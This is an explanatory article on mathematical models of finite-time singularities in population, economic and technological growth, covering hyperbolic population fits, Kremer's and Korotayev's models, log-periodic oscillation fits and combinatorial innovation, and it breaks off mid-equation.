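# Complexity singularities in technological and social systems

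## What a finite-time singularity is and what counts as complexity

A complexity singularity is a date at which a model of growing complexity in a society, a technology or a body of knowledge gives an infinite value. People, tools and ideas help produce more people, tools and ideas, and this feedback speeds up growth. In some equations, growth speeds up so much that the modeled quantity becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity, or blow-up.

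The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology in the 1950s. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, cites a 1958 tribute in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical change that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Two years later, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the world's population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Researchers have since written similar equations for economies, for cities and, in the TAP equation (short for Theory of the Adjacent Possible), for inventions that combine earlier inventions. Others hold that the growth of complexity is now near its peak rate, or that complexity slows growth. Almost nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, but researchers disagree about whether real growth follows such a curve, for how long,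 and what happens when it departs from the curve.

### The basic growth law

Many of the models share a core:

dX/dt = aX^(1+ε)

Here X is whatever grows, dX/dt is the amount it gains per year, a is a constant, and ε (epsilon) is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate g = aX^ε, which economists usually report as a yearly percentage.

With ε at zero, g never changes. That is exponential growth: at 2% a year X doubles every 34.65 years, for ever. With ε above zero the growth rate rises as X rises, and differentiating g shows how fast: dg/dt = εg². It follows that 1/g, which is a length of time, shrinks by ε years every year. At 2% growth 1/g is 50 years. If ε = 1, it loses a year every year and reaches zero after 50 years, at which point the growth rate is infinite and so is X. If ε = 0.15, it loses only 0.15 of a year each year, and the same starting rate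 leaves about 333 years. The general rule is:

time to blow-up = 1/(ε × current growth rate)

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) obtains the same date for a model in which ideas help produce further ideas. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) points out that any positive ε, however small, leads to a singularity. Weaker feedback only delays it.

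A weak feedback is also hard to detect. With ε = 0.15, X has to grow about a hundredfold before its growth rate doubles from 2% to 4%, which takes 167 years, half of the time before the singularity. The rate reaches 20% after 300 years and exceeds that only in the last 33.

When ε = 1, growth is hyperbolic and follows X = C/(t* − t), where t* is the date of the blow-up and C is a constant. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so if X initially grows at 2% a year, the doublings take 25 years, 12.5 years, 6.25 years and so on, for a total of 50 years.

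Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, give a version that needs no calculus. A population of two grows at 2% a year, and each time the population doubles, so does its growth rate. The doublings then take 34.65 years, 17.3, 8.7 and so on. As in Zeno's paradox of the arrow, there are infinitely many of these intervals, but they add up to a finite total, 69.3 years. The continuous equation gives 50 years because its growth rate rises from the first day instead of staying at 2% until the first doubling is complete. Its first doubling takes 25 years instead of 34.65, and every later one is shorter in the same proportion.

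### Slower and faster curves that never blow up

Growth in a finite space usually slows down. The logistic equation, which Pierre Verhulst introduced for populations, subtracts a term for crowding from exponential growth: dX/dt = kX − kX²/K. The result is an S-curve, in which the yearly gain rises until X reaches half of the ceiling K, the inflection point, and then falls. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, changes the minus sign to a plus, so that crowding helps growth and X becomes infinite in a finite time. While X is small, the squared term hardly matters in either version, and both curves look exponential.

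Between exponential growth and a blow-up there is a narrow strip, and the roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, explored its edge. He first tried exponents slightly above 1 and found that the blow-up receded but never vanished. Then he used logarithms, which grow more slowly than any power of X. Writing X' for dX/dt, two of his equations are:

X' = (1 + log X)X

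X' = (1 + log²X)X

The upper equation gives X = exp(exp(t) − 1), a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially but X stays finite at every date. The lower one gives X = exp(tan t), which goes to infinity as t approaches π/2, about 1.57. Substituting y for log X shows why. The upper equation becomes y' = 1 + y, so y grows exponentially, while the lower one becomes y' = 1 + y², which has the squared term of hyperbolic growth. The two curves are hard to tell apart from their early values, since both start at 1 and the double exponential is ahead at t = 1, at 5.6 against 4.7. At t = 1.5 the double exponential is at about 33 and the other curve is at 1.3 million.

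| Growth law | Equation | Growth rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | X' = kX(1 − X/K) | falls throughout | levels off at K |
| Exponential | X' = kX | constant | grows for ever |
| Double exponential | X' = kX log X | rises, finite at every date | grows for ever |
| Hyperbolic | X' = kX² | rises to infinity | blows up at t* |

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general test for a finite-time singularity. If X' = f(X), each small gain in X takes a time proportional to 1/f(X), and X becomes infinite in finite time when these times, added up from the starting level to infinity, have a finite sum (that is, when the integral of 1/f(X) converges). The sum is infinite for f(X) = X log X but finite for f(X) = X(log X)². Because the sum covers every level up to infinity, no finite stretch of data can show whether a singularity will occur without an assumption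 about the form of f. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Its growth rate is rising, but if the pattern continues, the quantity follows e^(0.05t²), which stays finite at every finite time.

The choice of formula is an assumption about how the world works, and a small difference in it can decide whether a model blows up. In a discussion that Sandberg quotes, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that a network's value to each user grows only as the logarithm of its size, so n users get a total value of n log n, whereas Metcalfe's formula gives n². If a network grows in proportion to its value, Kurzweil's formula leads to a double exponential and Metcalfe's to a blow-up. Moravec (1999) had found the same divide in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, which models computers that produce knowledge. Growth is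 exponential if the computers' combined power is proportional to existing knowledge, but the model blows up if the number of computers grows along with the power of each, because their combined power is then proportional to the square of knowledge.

### Infinite quantities, infinite rates and finite steps

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two events that forecasts of a singularity often conflate. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment, as in a double exponential. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They read the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity as a forecast of Type II, and Kurzweil's date of about 2045 as a forecast of Type I.

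Johansen and Sornette describe a case that fits neither type. If a quantity X satisfies X = exp(tX), it rises to e (about 2.72) as t approaches 1/e (about 0.37). X remains finite at that point, but its rate of change becomes infinite. A model of a society could similarly give an ordinary population size with an infinite rate of change.

All of these equations are continuous, so every gain immediately contributes to further growth, but real feedback takes time. A child needs two decades to become a researcher, and engineers must finish a machine before it can help build the next. Ord shows that if this delay has any lower limit above zero, growth cannot blow up, because only finitely many rounds have passed by any given date and each has added a finite amount. With gains of X² per round, for instance, growth is double exponential, whereas the continuous equation blows up.

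For X to reach infinity in a finite time, the rounds have to shorten towards zero fast enough for their lengths to have a finite sum. Halving each time is enough, as in Sornette and Cauwels' population, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not shorten fast enough, because their sum is infinite. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. A process that multiplies X by 2^X in every round never blows up if the nth round takes time 1/n, whereas a process that adds only 1/n in the nth round does blow up if that round takes time 1/n^1.01. Whether X blows up therefore depends on how fast the rounds shorten, and the size of the gains hardly matters so long as they do not fade too quickly.

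Ord is writing about AI systems that design their successors, but the theorem applies to any feedback that works in rounds, including feedback whose rounds involve childbirth and schooling. It is hard to rebut as an argument against a literal infinity, but it is a much weaker argument against acceleration, because growth can be faster than any exponential even when the length of a round is fixed.

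### What stands in for complexity

X stands for complexity, meaning the number of different parts in a system and the number of links and levels among them. No instrument measures this directly, so researchers use substitute measures, which can give quite different curves for the same history.

The most direct substitute is a count of the kinds of parts, such as cell types in an animal, genes in a genome or products in an economy. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the astrophysicist Chaisson (2014) rejects such counts because humans have fewer genes (about 22,300) than a scorpion (33,000), a banana (37,000) or an apple (57,000). Counting parts also leaves out how they connect, and the total depends on how finely the observer sorts them.

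Another measure of complexity is the number of levels of organisation. Cells joined to form multicellular organisms, and some organisms joined to form societies. The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin called such a step a metasystem transition. Sandberg regards the idea as largely qualitative because it gives no growth rate without a detailed account of how the subsystems behave. It is also hard to fit a curve to so few known transitions. Division of labour, measured by counting occupations or specialised roles, is closer to the everyday sense of a complex society. But this count omits the work of coordinating the roles, and it rises when a census divides its categories more finely, even if the society hasn't changed.

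Chaisson prefers to measure complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per second and per gram. Total energy would be a poor measure because a star has far more of it than a flower but is simpler. Energy rate density is attractive because it applies to stars, animals and societies alike. *An Economy Viewed as a Far-from-Equilibrium System* reports values of about 4 joules per second per kilogram for a hunter-gatherer society and 200 for a modern one. But Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li (2020), in *Life's Energy and Information*, reworked Chaisson's estimates for living things and found no support for the claim that more advanced organisms use more energy per unit of mass. Most forms of life fall within the same range. Makarieva and her colleagues suspect that modern civilisation's high consumption is a sign of instability rather than order. Energy rate density also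 ignores what the energy achieves, so a wasteful engine scores higher than an efficient one that does the same work.

Writers on very long-term change often look at the spacing of milestones, the major transitions in the history of life and society. Theodore Modis, who collected such dates from many sources, assumed that the jump in complexity at each milestone is inversely proportional to the wait until the next. That assumption largely determines the result. If the gaps shrink by a constant factor, they have a finite sum, as in Zeno's paradox, and the jumps grow without limit as the end of the series approaches, whatever happened at the milestones themselves. Sandberg adds that people know more about recent events and find them more dramatic, and that authors can pick milestones that suit them, knowingly or not. One series he reviews, based on five data points, converges on 2053.

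Economic models mostly use a stock of knowledge. The exponent 1 + ε then measures the returns to knowledge, written φ, and any φ above 1 produces a blow-up. But knowledge has no natural unit. By Rescher's law, which Sandberg cites, the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only as the logarithm of the money invested, while second-rate findings may keep pace with it. If investment rises exponentially, the number of first-rate findings therefore grows linearly, while the number of second-rate findings may grow exponentially. A stock also captures little of how the pieces of knowledge depend on one another.

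Some of these differences don't affect whether there is a singularity. Switching between a quantity and its logarithm cannot create or remove one, as Ord notes, because both go to infinity on the same date, although the switch can turn an exponential into a straight line. But one substitute for complexity can become infinite while another stays finite, if only the second has a ceiling. For example, a machine's mean time between failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%, but all that happens is that the machine stops failing.

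### Nine meanings of "technological singularity"

Many writers use the phrase for events that involve no infinity. Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature:

- Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
- Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves and become smarter still, in a strong feedback.
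- Emergence of superintelligence: minds greater than human ones appear, by whatever route.
- Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee.
- Phase transition: a new form of organisation replaces the old one.
- Complexity disaster: growing complexity and interconnection bring larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis after which the dynamics must be different.
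- Inflexion point: growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is its midpoint.
- Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in a finite time.

Sandberg credits the idea of a complexity disaster to Johansen and Sornette and to the physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues, who study cities. The same mathematics can describe a complexity disaster and an intelligence explosion, since both involve increasing returns, but the feedback differs. In an intelligence explosion, the ability that grows is the ability to make further improvements, so the feedback could in principle occur within a single laboratory while the surrounding society stayed the same. A complexity disaster requires a society, because both its gains and its instability come from connections among many people, firms and machines. It could happen without any machine intelligence.

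Taken literally, the equations imply infinite progress, but Sandberg finds few if any people who think this plausible. He names one possible exception, Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, which places an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe. Critics who dismiss the whole subject because nothing physical can be infinite are mostly attacking a claim that almost nobody makes.

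### Infinity as a sign of regime change

Sandberg compares the infinity in a growth model to the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which show where the theories stop applying but give no reason to discard them elsewhere. He would likewise judge a growth model more by its fit to the past and present than by its failure at some future date. Johansen and Sornette hold that singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Their example is a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the ideal equations, it turns ever faster and completes infinitely many rotations in a finite time, but on a real table, air drag and friction stop it abruptly just before then. Sornette and Cauwels add the example of a drop hanging from a tap. As the drop's neck thins, the stress on it grows, which thins it faster, and the equations break down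 at about the moment when the drop falls. In both cases, the equations describe the approach to the singularity well and place it close to the time of a real event, although the infinity itself never occurs.

A growth model can fail well before its predicted singularity, sometimes because its derivation relies on an approximation that stops holding. The equation in *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), dy/dt = (y + Ky²)/τ, is valid only while Ky is much smaller than 1, and y grows too large for this as the blow-up date approaches. Other models fail because of known biological limits. Under hyperbolic growth, the time a population takes to grow by a given factor shrinks in proportion to the time left before the singularity, but people can have children only so fast. Sergey Kapitza, whose work Sandberg reviews, removed the singularity from the hyperbolic model of population by accounting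 for the limits of human reproduction.

A "regime change" can take very different forms. Ord points out that the curve levels off if the quantity has a maximum, while a minimum length for each round can leave the quantity growing exponentially, at a much higher rate than before. In the financial markets that Sornette and Cauwels study, the new regime may be a crash.

The economists Hakenes and Irmen, whose work Sandberg discusses, consider a model implausible if knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. They therefore exclude φ above 1. They also exclude φ below 1 because of its behaviour in the distant past, which leaves only φ = 1, or exponential growth. Sandberg replies that we should not expect such an abstract model to hold for all time. This seems right, because physical growth cannot stay exponential forever either. Even a civilisation that expanded at the speed of light would occupy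 a volume that grew only as the cube of time.

On the regime-change reading, however, growth should slow before the singularity date instead of becoming infinite, so a slowdown cannot refute it. Nor can a slowdown distinguish it from a plain logistic curve, which would also slow down. The evidence therefore has to come from the period when growth was still speeding up. It depends on whether a hyperbola fits that period better than simpler curves do, and whether anyone can identify a feedback strong enough to have produced such growth.

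## The view that larger, better-connected populations grow hyperbolically

Population growth may involve such a feedback. A larger population has more inventors, trade and communication spread their inventions to everyone else, and the inventions let the land support more people. Researchers who hold this view argue that this loop made the human population grow hyperbolically for most of recorded history. Some extend the argument to economic output and stock prices.

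### Coalitions against nature

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, derived a growth law from a claim about cooperation. They began with the textbook equation d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, where *N* is the number of individuals and *a*, which they called productivity, is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. This assumption gives the logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

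Von Foerster and colleagues thought this might be wrong for creatures that communicate. In game theory terms, creatures that cannot communicate play a many-player game in which one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. Creatures that can communicate form coalitions, and if the coalitions grow to include everybody, the whole population becomes a single player with nature as its only opponent. A bigger coalition is more versatile, so it may protect its members better and raise their standard of living, and productivity then rises with population size. They cited the long build-up of social organisation, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication as evidence that humans are such creatures.

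They assumed that productivity depends on numbers through a power law:

a = a0 N^(1/k)

The data would have to supply the constants a0 and k. Substituting this into the textbook equation gives

dN/dt = a0 N^(1+1/k)

which is the basic growth law from earlier, with ε = 1/k. Dividing both sides by N^(1+1/k) and integrating shows that the quantity kN^(−1/k) shrinks by a0 every year. It reaches zero at some date t0, and N is then infinite. Before that date kN^(−1/k) = a0(t0 − t), and solving for N gives

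N = K/(t0 − t)^k, where K = (k/a0)^k

The growth rate at any moment is k/(t0 − t). When k is exactly 1, the curve is a hyperbola.

### The 1960 fit and its jokes

To test the formula, they collected 24 estimates of the world's population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to repeat another. A least-squares fit gave t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, with K at about 179 billion. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, growth is almost exactly hyperbolic. The formula implied that the population was growing by about 1.5% a year in 1960 and would double within 34 years.

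Others had noticed the same pattern. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, traces it to a 1951 paper by André de Cailleux and counts several rediscoveries between 1958 and 1979, which put the date at which the population would become infinite somewhere between 2005 and 2027. For a generation after 1960, the actual population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 it was 5 billion, while the formula gives 4.7 billion. Umpleby's bibliography, in *Papers on World Population*, lists a note by Umpleby in *Science* from that year, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By 1999 the population had fallen below the formula's prediction.

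For antiquity, the fit depends heavily on which population estimates one uses. The formula gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ, whereas the nine sources that Taagepera averages give between 150 and 300 million. The 7% error is thus measured against one set of guesses, and the true error for antiquity could be far larger.

The article is partly humorous. The date 2026.87 corresponds to Friday 13 November 2026, though a margin of five and a half years makes the exact day meaningless. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards to a population of one, an "Adam" who lived about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "will be squeezed to death". They thought the pessimists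 of the day were wrong to fear famine, because technology had kept pace with population growth for a hundred generations.

Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. They thought the level itself mattered much less than finding a way to maintain it. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, the mechanism had to limit births, which in 1960 meant halving the birth rate to a little over two children per family. They mentioned proposals to tax larger families and to send surplus people into space permanently.

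Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reports discussing the 1960 paper with von Foerster, who described its forecast as tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that a fixed formula is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself, and to urge people to act on population growth before a finite planet forced them to. Rocha is recalling an old conversation, but the 1960 text supports this account, because a peoplo-stat would be pointless if the infinity were unavoidable. However, the hypothesis that productivity rises with population was meant seriously, and later researchers tried to explain why it should be true.

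### Kremer's model: more people, more ideas

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, replaced the coalition with an economic mechanism. Let N again be the population and T the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, total output is

Y = T N^α

where α lies between 0 and 1, so that each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per head is Y/N = T N^(α−1), which falls as the population grows unless technology improves.

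The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Above some subsistence income ȳ people multiply, and below it their numbers shrink. If this adjustment is immediate, income always equals ȳ, and technology alone determines how many people there are:

N = (T/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer treats one-third as a generous estimate of 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land. The population is then proportional to the cube of the technology level T, so technology that is 10% better supports 33% more people.

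Technology in turn depends on people. Ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves it just as available to everyone else. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers will use it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something however large the population is, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people:

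T'/T = gN

where g is research productivity per person. By the Malthusian equation, the population's growth rate is 1/(1−α) times that of technology. Putting the two together gives

N' = [g/(1−α)] N²

which is hyperbolic growth, with ε = 1.

The conclusion also holds under a much weaker assumption about research. Following the economist Charles Jones, Kremer also considers T' = gN^ψ T^φ, where φ is the returns to knowledge and ψ measures how research output depends on the number of people. The population's growth rate is then proportional to N raised to the power ψ − (1−φ)(1−α). Any positive power produces a blow-up, and if ψ is 1 and land's share is one-third, the power is positive for any φ above −2. A blow-up would require φ above 1 if the number of researchers were fixed, but in Kremer's model it can occur even if each idea makes the next one harder to find, because better technology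 also increases the number of people looking for ideas.

The model depends far more on the Malthusian step. That step holds only as long as people have more children when their incomes rise, which they have largely stopped doing in rich countries.

Kremer argues that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is that of the whole area within which they travel. This is his reply to the objection that populous countries such as China and India were not the main sources of modern inventions. Belgium is rich despite its small population because its people can use technology invented elsewhere. Kremer also accepts that poor people may have less chance to do research. That can hold back a populous country at a given time, but it does not weaken the feedback over the centuries if average income stays near subsistence.

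Kremer found that the population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size in estimates reaching back to 1 million BC. He also tested his theory by comparing regions that could not exchange ideas. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If all five started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

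By 1500 their technology ranked in the same order as their land area. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120.

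The comparison is striking because it does not depend on ancient population counts or on fitting a curve. But it has only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the size of the gaps between them. When Kremer set the model's constant to match the Old World's density in 1500, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the 0.36 in his table. The test supports a link between population size and invention, but it does not show that the link is strong enough to produce hyperbolic growth.

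### Korotayev's rising ceiling

Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues built a model in which the population no longer adjusts instantly. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, gives its two equations:

N' = a(bT − N)N

T' = cNT

The upper equation is a logistic curve whose ceiling, bT, is the number of people that current technology can support. The lower equation is the same as Kremer's research equation. The population grows towards the ceiling, and as it grows, it raises the ceiling faster.

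The pair of equations produces a hyperbola because the population settles at a constant fraction of the ceiling, bT. If N is far below bT, it grows faster than technology and catches up. If N is very close to bT, it grows more slowly and falls behind. The two growth rates match when N = [a/(a+c)]bT. From then on, the population grows at the same rate as technology, which is cN, so N' = cN². The population never quite reaches the limit of its food supply, but the curve is the same as in Kremer's model.

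Heylighen reports that the equations explain over 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. This figure mostly reflects the fit to the last few centuries, which contribute nearly all of the variation because the population had grown many times larger by then. A curve can miss ancient populations by a wide margin and still score very high. The result does show that two short equations with a plausible meaning can reproduce the whole rise, which an ordinary logistic or exponential curve cannot.

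Taagepera, a political scientist, had published a more general model of this feedback in 1976. The growth rate of the population is proportional to T^n and that of technology to N^m, which together give N' proportional to N^(1+m). Kremer's and Korotayev's models correspond to n = m = 1. The exponent m would be 1 if only the number of innovators mattered, and Taagepera expects it to be higher if innovators also stimulate one another. His own fit, to estimates from AD 400 to 1900, gives m = 1.43, which supports the idea that connections matter as well as numbers. But in the same fit the population becomes infinite in 1980. He starts at 400 because the population had stagnated for the previous four centuries, and he stops at 1900 because he thinks the slowdown had begun to affect later figures. Both choices are defensible, and they make the critical date almost half a century earlier than the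 one von Foerster and his colleagues found.

### Models that remove the infinity

In 1979, Taagepera added limits to his equations. As Sandberg sets them out, technology follows

T' = h[N/(U + N)]^m T

where U is a characteristic population size. While N is far below U, more people mean faster progress, as before. Once N is far above U, the bracket is close to 1, and technology grows at the fixed rate h however many people there are. The population's growth rate likewise has a maximum, which no technology can raise. A further term slows the population as it uses up nonrenewable resources. Since a blow-up requires growth rates that rise without limit, these equations cannot produce one.

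As long as the population is small, technology is primitive and resources are plentiful, the limits have almost no effect and growth is hyperbolic. Later growth depends on which limit people meet first. If resources run short, the population levels off and probably declines. If societies first learn to recycle, or at least to keep consumption per person from rising, hyperbolic growth continues until they meet another limit. If the population becomes very large while resources remain, technology grows exponentially and the population follows a double exponential. According to Sandberg, Taagepera noted that the switch from one kind of growth to another can still be a crisis, possibly a very short one.

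The physicist Sergey Kapitza expressed the limits of human reproduction in a single extra constant. Under hyperbolic growth, the yearly increase is C/(t* − t)², which becomes infinite at t*. In the form that Taagepera quotes, Kapitza's equation is

N' = C/[(t* − t)² + τ²]

where τ is a time comparable to the active part of a human life. Centuries before t*, τ² is negligible and the curve is a hyperbola. At t* itself, the yearly increase reaches a maximum of C/τ² and then declines, as a mirror image of its rise. The population ends at πC/τ, twice its size at t*. If τ is 45 years and C is the 179 billion of the 1960 fit, the final population is about 12.5 billion.

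The critical date therefore becomes an inflection point, which Kapitza's model places around the year 2000. The equation describes the slowdown that follows but does not explain it, because it leaves out wages, schools and contraception. A finite lifespan explains why growth cannot become infinite, but does not by itself explain why growth should stop.

Taagepera's 2014 curve also levels off. It is

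N = 3.83 billion / [ln(1.28 + e^((1980−t)/22.9))]^0.70

Long before 1980 the exponential term is enormous, its logarithm is (1980 − t)/22.9, and the formula reduces to Taagepera's earlier power law. Long after 1980 that term vanishes, which leaves a constant population of 10.2 billion. The rise from 10% to 25% of this ceiling takes 120 years, and the rise from 75% to 90% takes only 26, because technology keeps pushing back the limits almost until the end. In an ordinary logistic curve, the two rises take equally long. The ceiling is close to the one that United Nations demographers derived from birth rates and ages, although Taagepera used only population totals. With five adjustable constants, the formula can fit many different curves, and Taagepera warns that early growth is a poor guide to an eventual ceiling. In 1924 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to world population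 and predicted a maximum of 2 billion.

### Johansen and Sornette's accelerating oscillations

The physicists Johansen and Sornette looked for the same acceleration outside demography. They used United Nations population figures and estimates of world output for the last 2,000 years, the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790, the S&P index from 1871, and several regional and world stock indices from the 20th century. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but all these series curve upwards. Plain power laws fitted them much better than exponentials, but left the critical date uncertain. The best fits gave 2078 for population, and 2067 and 2068 for the two American indices.

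All of the series also swing above and below the smooth curve. Johansen and Sornette argued that these swings are part of the approach to a singularity, and added a term for them:

N = A + (t* − t)^z [B + C cos(ω ln(t* − t) + δ)]

The cosine depends on the logarithm of the remaining time, so the oscillations speed up as the date approaches. With ω at about 6, the value they found, each swing is about 2.8 times shorter than the one before, so a swing of 280 years is followed by one of 100 years and then one of 36. Physicists call this pattern log-periodic, and it appears in models of cracking materials and black hole formation.

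Adding the oscillations moved the best-fit date for population to 2056. To test the stability of this date, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, dropping up to three points from the beginning or the end and in one case adding a point for 1999. From these fits they settled on 2052 ± 10. A more elaborate formula of the same kind, fitted to 210 years of the Dow Jones index, gave 2053 and nearly the same ω.

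The standard objection is that a formula with enough adjustable parameters will fit almost anything. The plain power law has four (A, B, z and t*), and the oscillations add an amplitude, a frequency and a phase. A curve with seven parameters can match many bumps in a short series, whatever caused them. People who already expect a singularity are also more likely to try curves that contain one, as Sandberg warned about milestone series.

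Johansen and Sornette reply that only three of the seven parameters really count. For any choice of t*, z and ω, linear equations fix A, B and C, and the phase only sets the unit of time. They add that including the oscillations reduced the typical error by about three quarters, and that the results hardly changed in seven of the eight versions. They also found the same frequency when they subtracted the trend and searched separately for regular cycles. Finally, they argue from theory that singularities in nature commonly have such oscillations.

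Much of this reply is weak. A constant obtained from a linear equation is still fitted to the data, and so is a phase. The eight versions share most of their data points, and the one that disagreed ended in 1970, before the slowdown. The trend they subtracted came from the same fit the search was supposed to check. They concede that all population figures for past centuries are statistical reconstructions, so some of the swings may be products of the method. For the Dow Jones index, many combinations of constants fitted about equally well, and they kept only those in which ω and z resembled the values from earlier stock-market crashes. The agreement with the population's ω therefore results partly from this selection.

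They also cite a study by Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou, who found a log-periodic pattern in the dates of economic crises since the Neolithic, converging on 2080 ± 30. The dates are compatible, but the intervals in that study shrink by a factor of only 1.32 each time. The upward bend in all these series is much better established than the oscillations or the date.

If population, output and share prices really do share a singularity date, that needs an explanation, since each could have had its own. Johansen and Sornette show that when variables speed up one another's growth, they can all reach a singularity at the same time. In one of their examples, the population is constant, the economy invests a fixed share of its output in capital, and technology grows at a rate proportional to T^θ M^β, where T is the level of technology and M is capital. Technology alone would reach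 a singularity only if θ were above 1. With capital growing too, both reach one on the same date if θ + β exceeds 1, because better technology produces more capital, which pays for more research.

Their most distinctive conclusion from this is that further innovation cannot prevent the singularity and that "in fact it feeds it". The accelerating curve already consists of inventions that each removed a limit, after which the population and the economy grew faster towards the next one. Another great invention, such as a way to mine the oceans, would therefore keep the world on the curve rather than relieve the pressure of growth and postpone the end of the era. The argument is sound if the feedback keeps its strength, but it would not apply to an invention that weakens the feedback, such as contraception.

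### What they expect at the critical date

Kremer thinks the feedback ends because it makes people rich. Populations can grow only so fast, so once technology improves faster than that, income rises above subsistence. At first this leads to larger families, but at higher incomes parents' time becomes more valuable, they invest more in each child's education, and they have fewer children. Population growth then slows without famine or environmental collapse. Technological growth can keep speeding up for some time afterwards, and in the version with φ below 1 it eventually becomes steady.

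Taagepera expects the world population to level off at about 10 billion by 2100 if nothing fundamental changes. People might settle the sea floor, Antarctica or other planets and start another period of growth. He also thinks the population could fall, because modern transport spreads infections quickly and a single worldwide civilisation that collapsed would have no neighbour from which recovery could spread. Technical change might reach a psychological limit if people have to retrain more and more often.

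Heylighen argues that hyperbolic growth has shifted from the number of people to what each person can do. When life is safe, parents raise fewer children and invest more in their health and education, and healthier, better-educated people innovate more. He expects the acceleration to end around 2040, give or take a decade or two, in a metasystem transition to a "global brain", a network of people and computers that solves problems as a single system. The date is a rough consensus of other authors' estimates, and he puts little weight on it. "Human potential", the quantity that is now supposed to grow hyperbolically, is hard to measure, so this version of the view is much harder to test than one based on population size.

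Johansen and Sornette expect an abrupt change of regime around 2052 and believe that it has already begun. Population growth peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their date. They regard this as the usual rounding-off of a singularity in a finite system, since 80 years is only 4% of the period they studied. They are much less sure what comes next. In their gloomiest scenario, humanity enters a severe recession as it exhausts the planet, and wealthy communities shut themselves off from everyone else. They also describe a gradual move to an economy in balance with nature, in which people value knowledge and art above material goods because sharing an idea does not use it up. Alternatively, people might colonise other planets. Growth would then speed up again after a pause and lead to another singularity, probably centuries from now.

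## The view that recombining existing technologies makes innovation explode

In the population models, inventions accumulate faster because more people are looking for them. In another group of models, invention speeds up even without population growth. New technologies mostly combine older ones, so each invention becomes an ingredient for later ones, and the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of ingredients. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his co-authors argue that this process, combinatorial innovation, kept technology almost unchanged for hundreds of thousands of years and then made it explode. Their models count the kinds of goods or tools. As the count rises, the items also become more complex, because each new one combines features of several earlier ones.

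### The adjacent possible and the TAP equation

Kauffman calls the things that could arise next, given what exists now, the adjacent possible. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the aeroplane, which combines a glider with an internal combustion engine. The aeroplane entered the adjacent possible once both existed, although nothing forced anyone to build it. After someone did, it could be used in further inventions, so the adjacent possible grew again.

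The boundary of the adjacent possible is loose. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, place the Space Shuttle inside it as early as Robert Goddard's work on rockets in the early 20th century, although the Shuttle also needed electronic computers, which nobody had yet built. The TAP equation is stricter, because every new item combines items that existed one step earlier. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

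M(t+1) = (1 − μ)M(t) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i)

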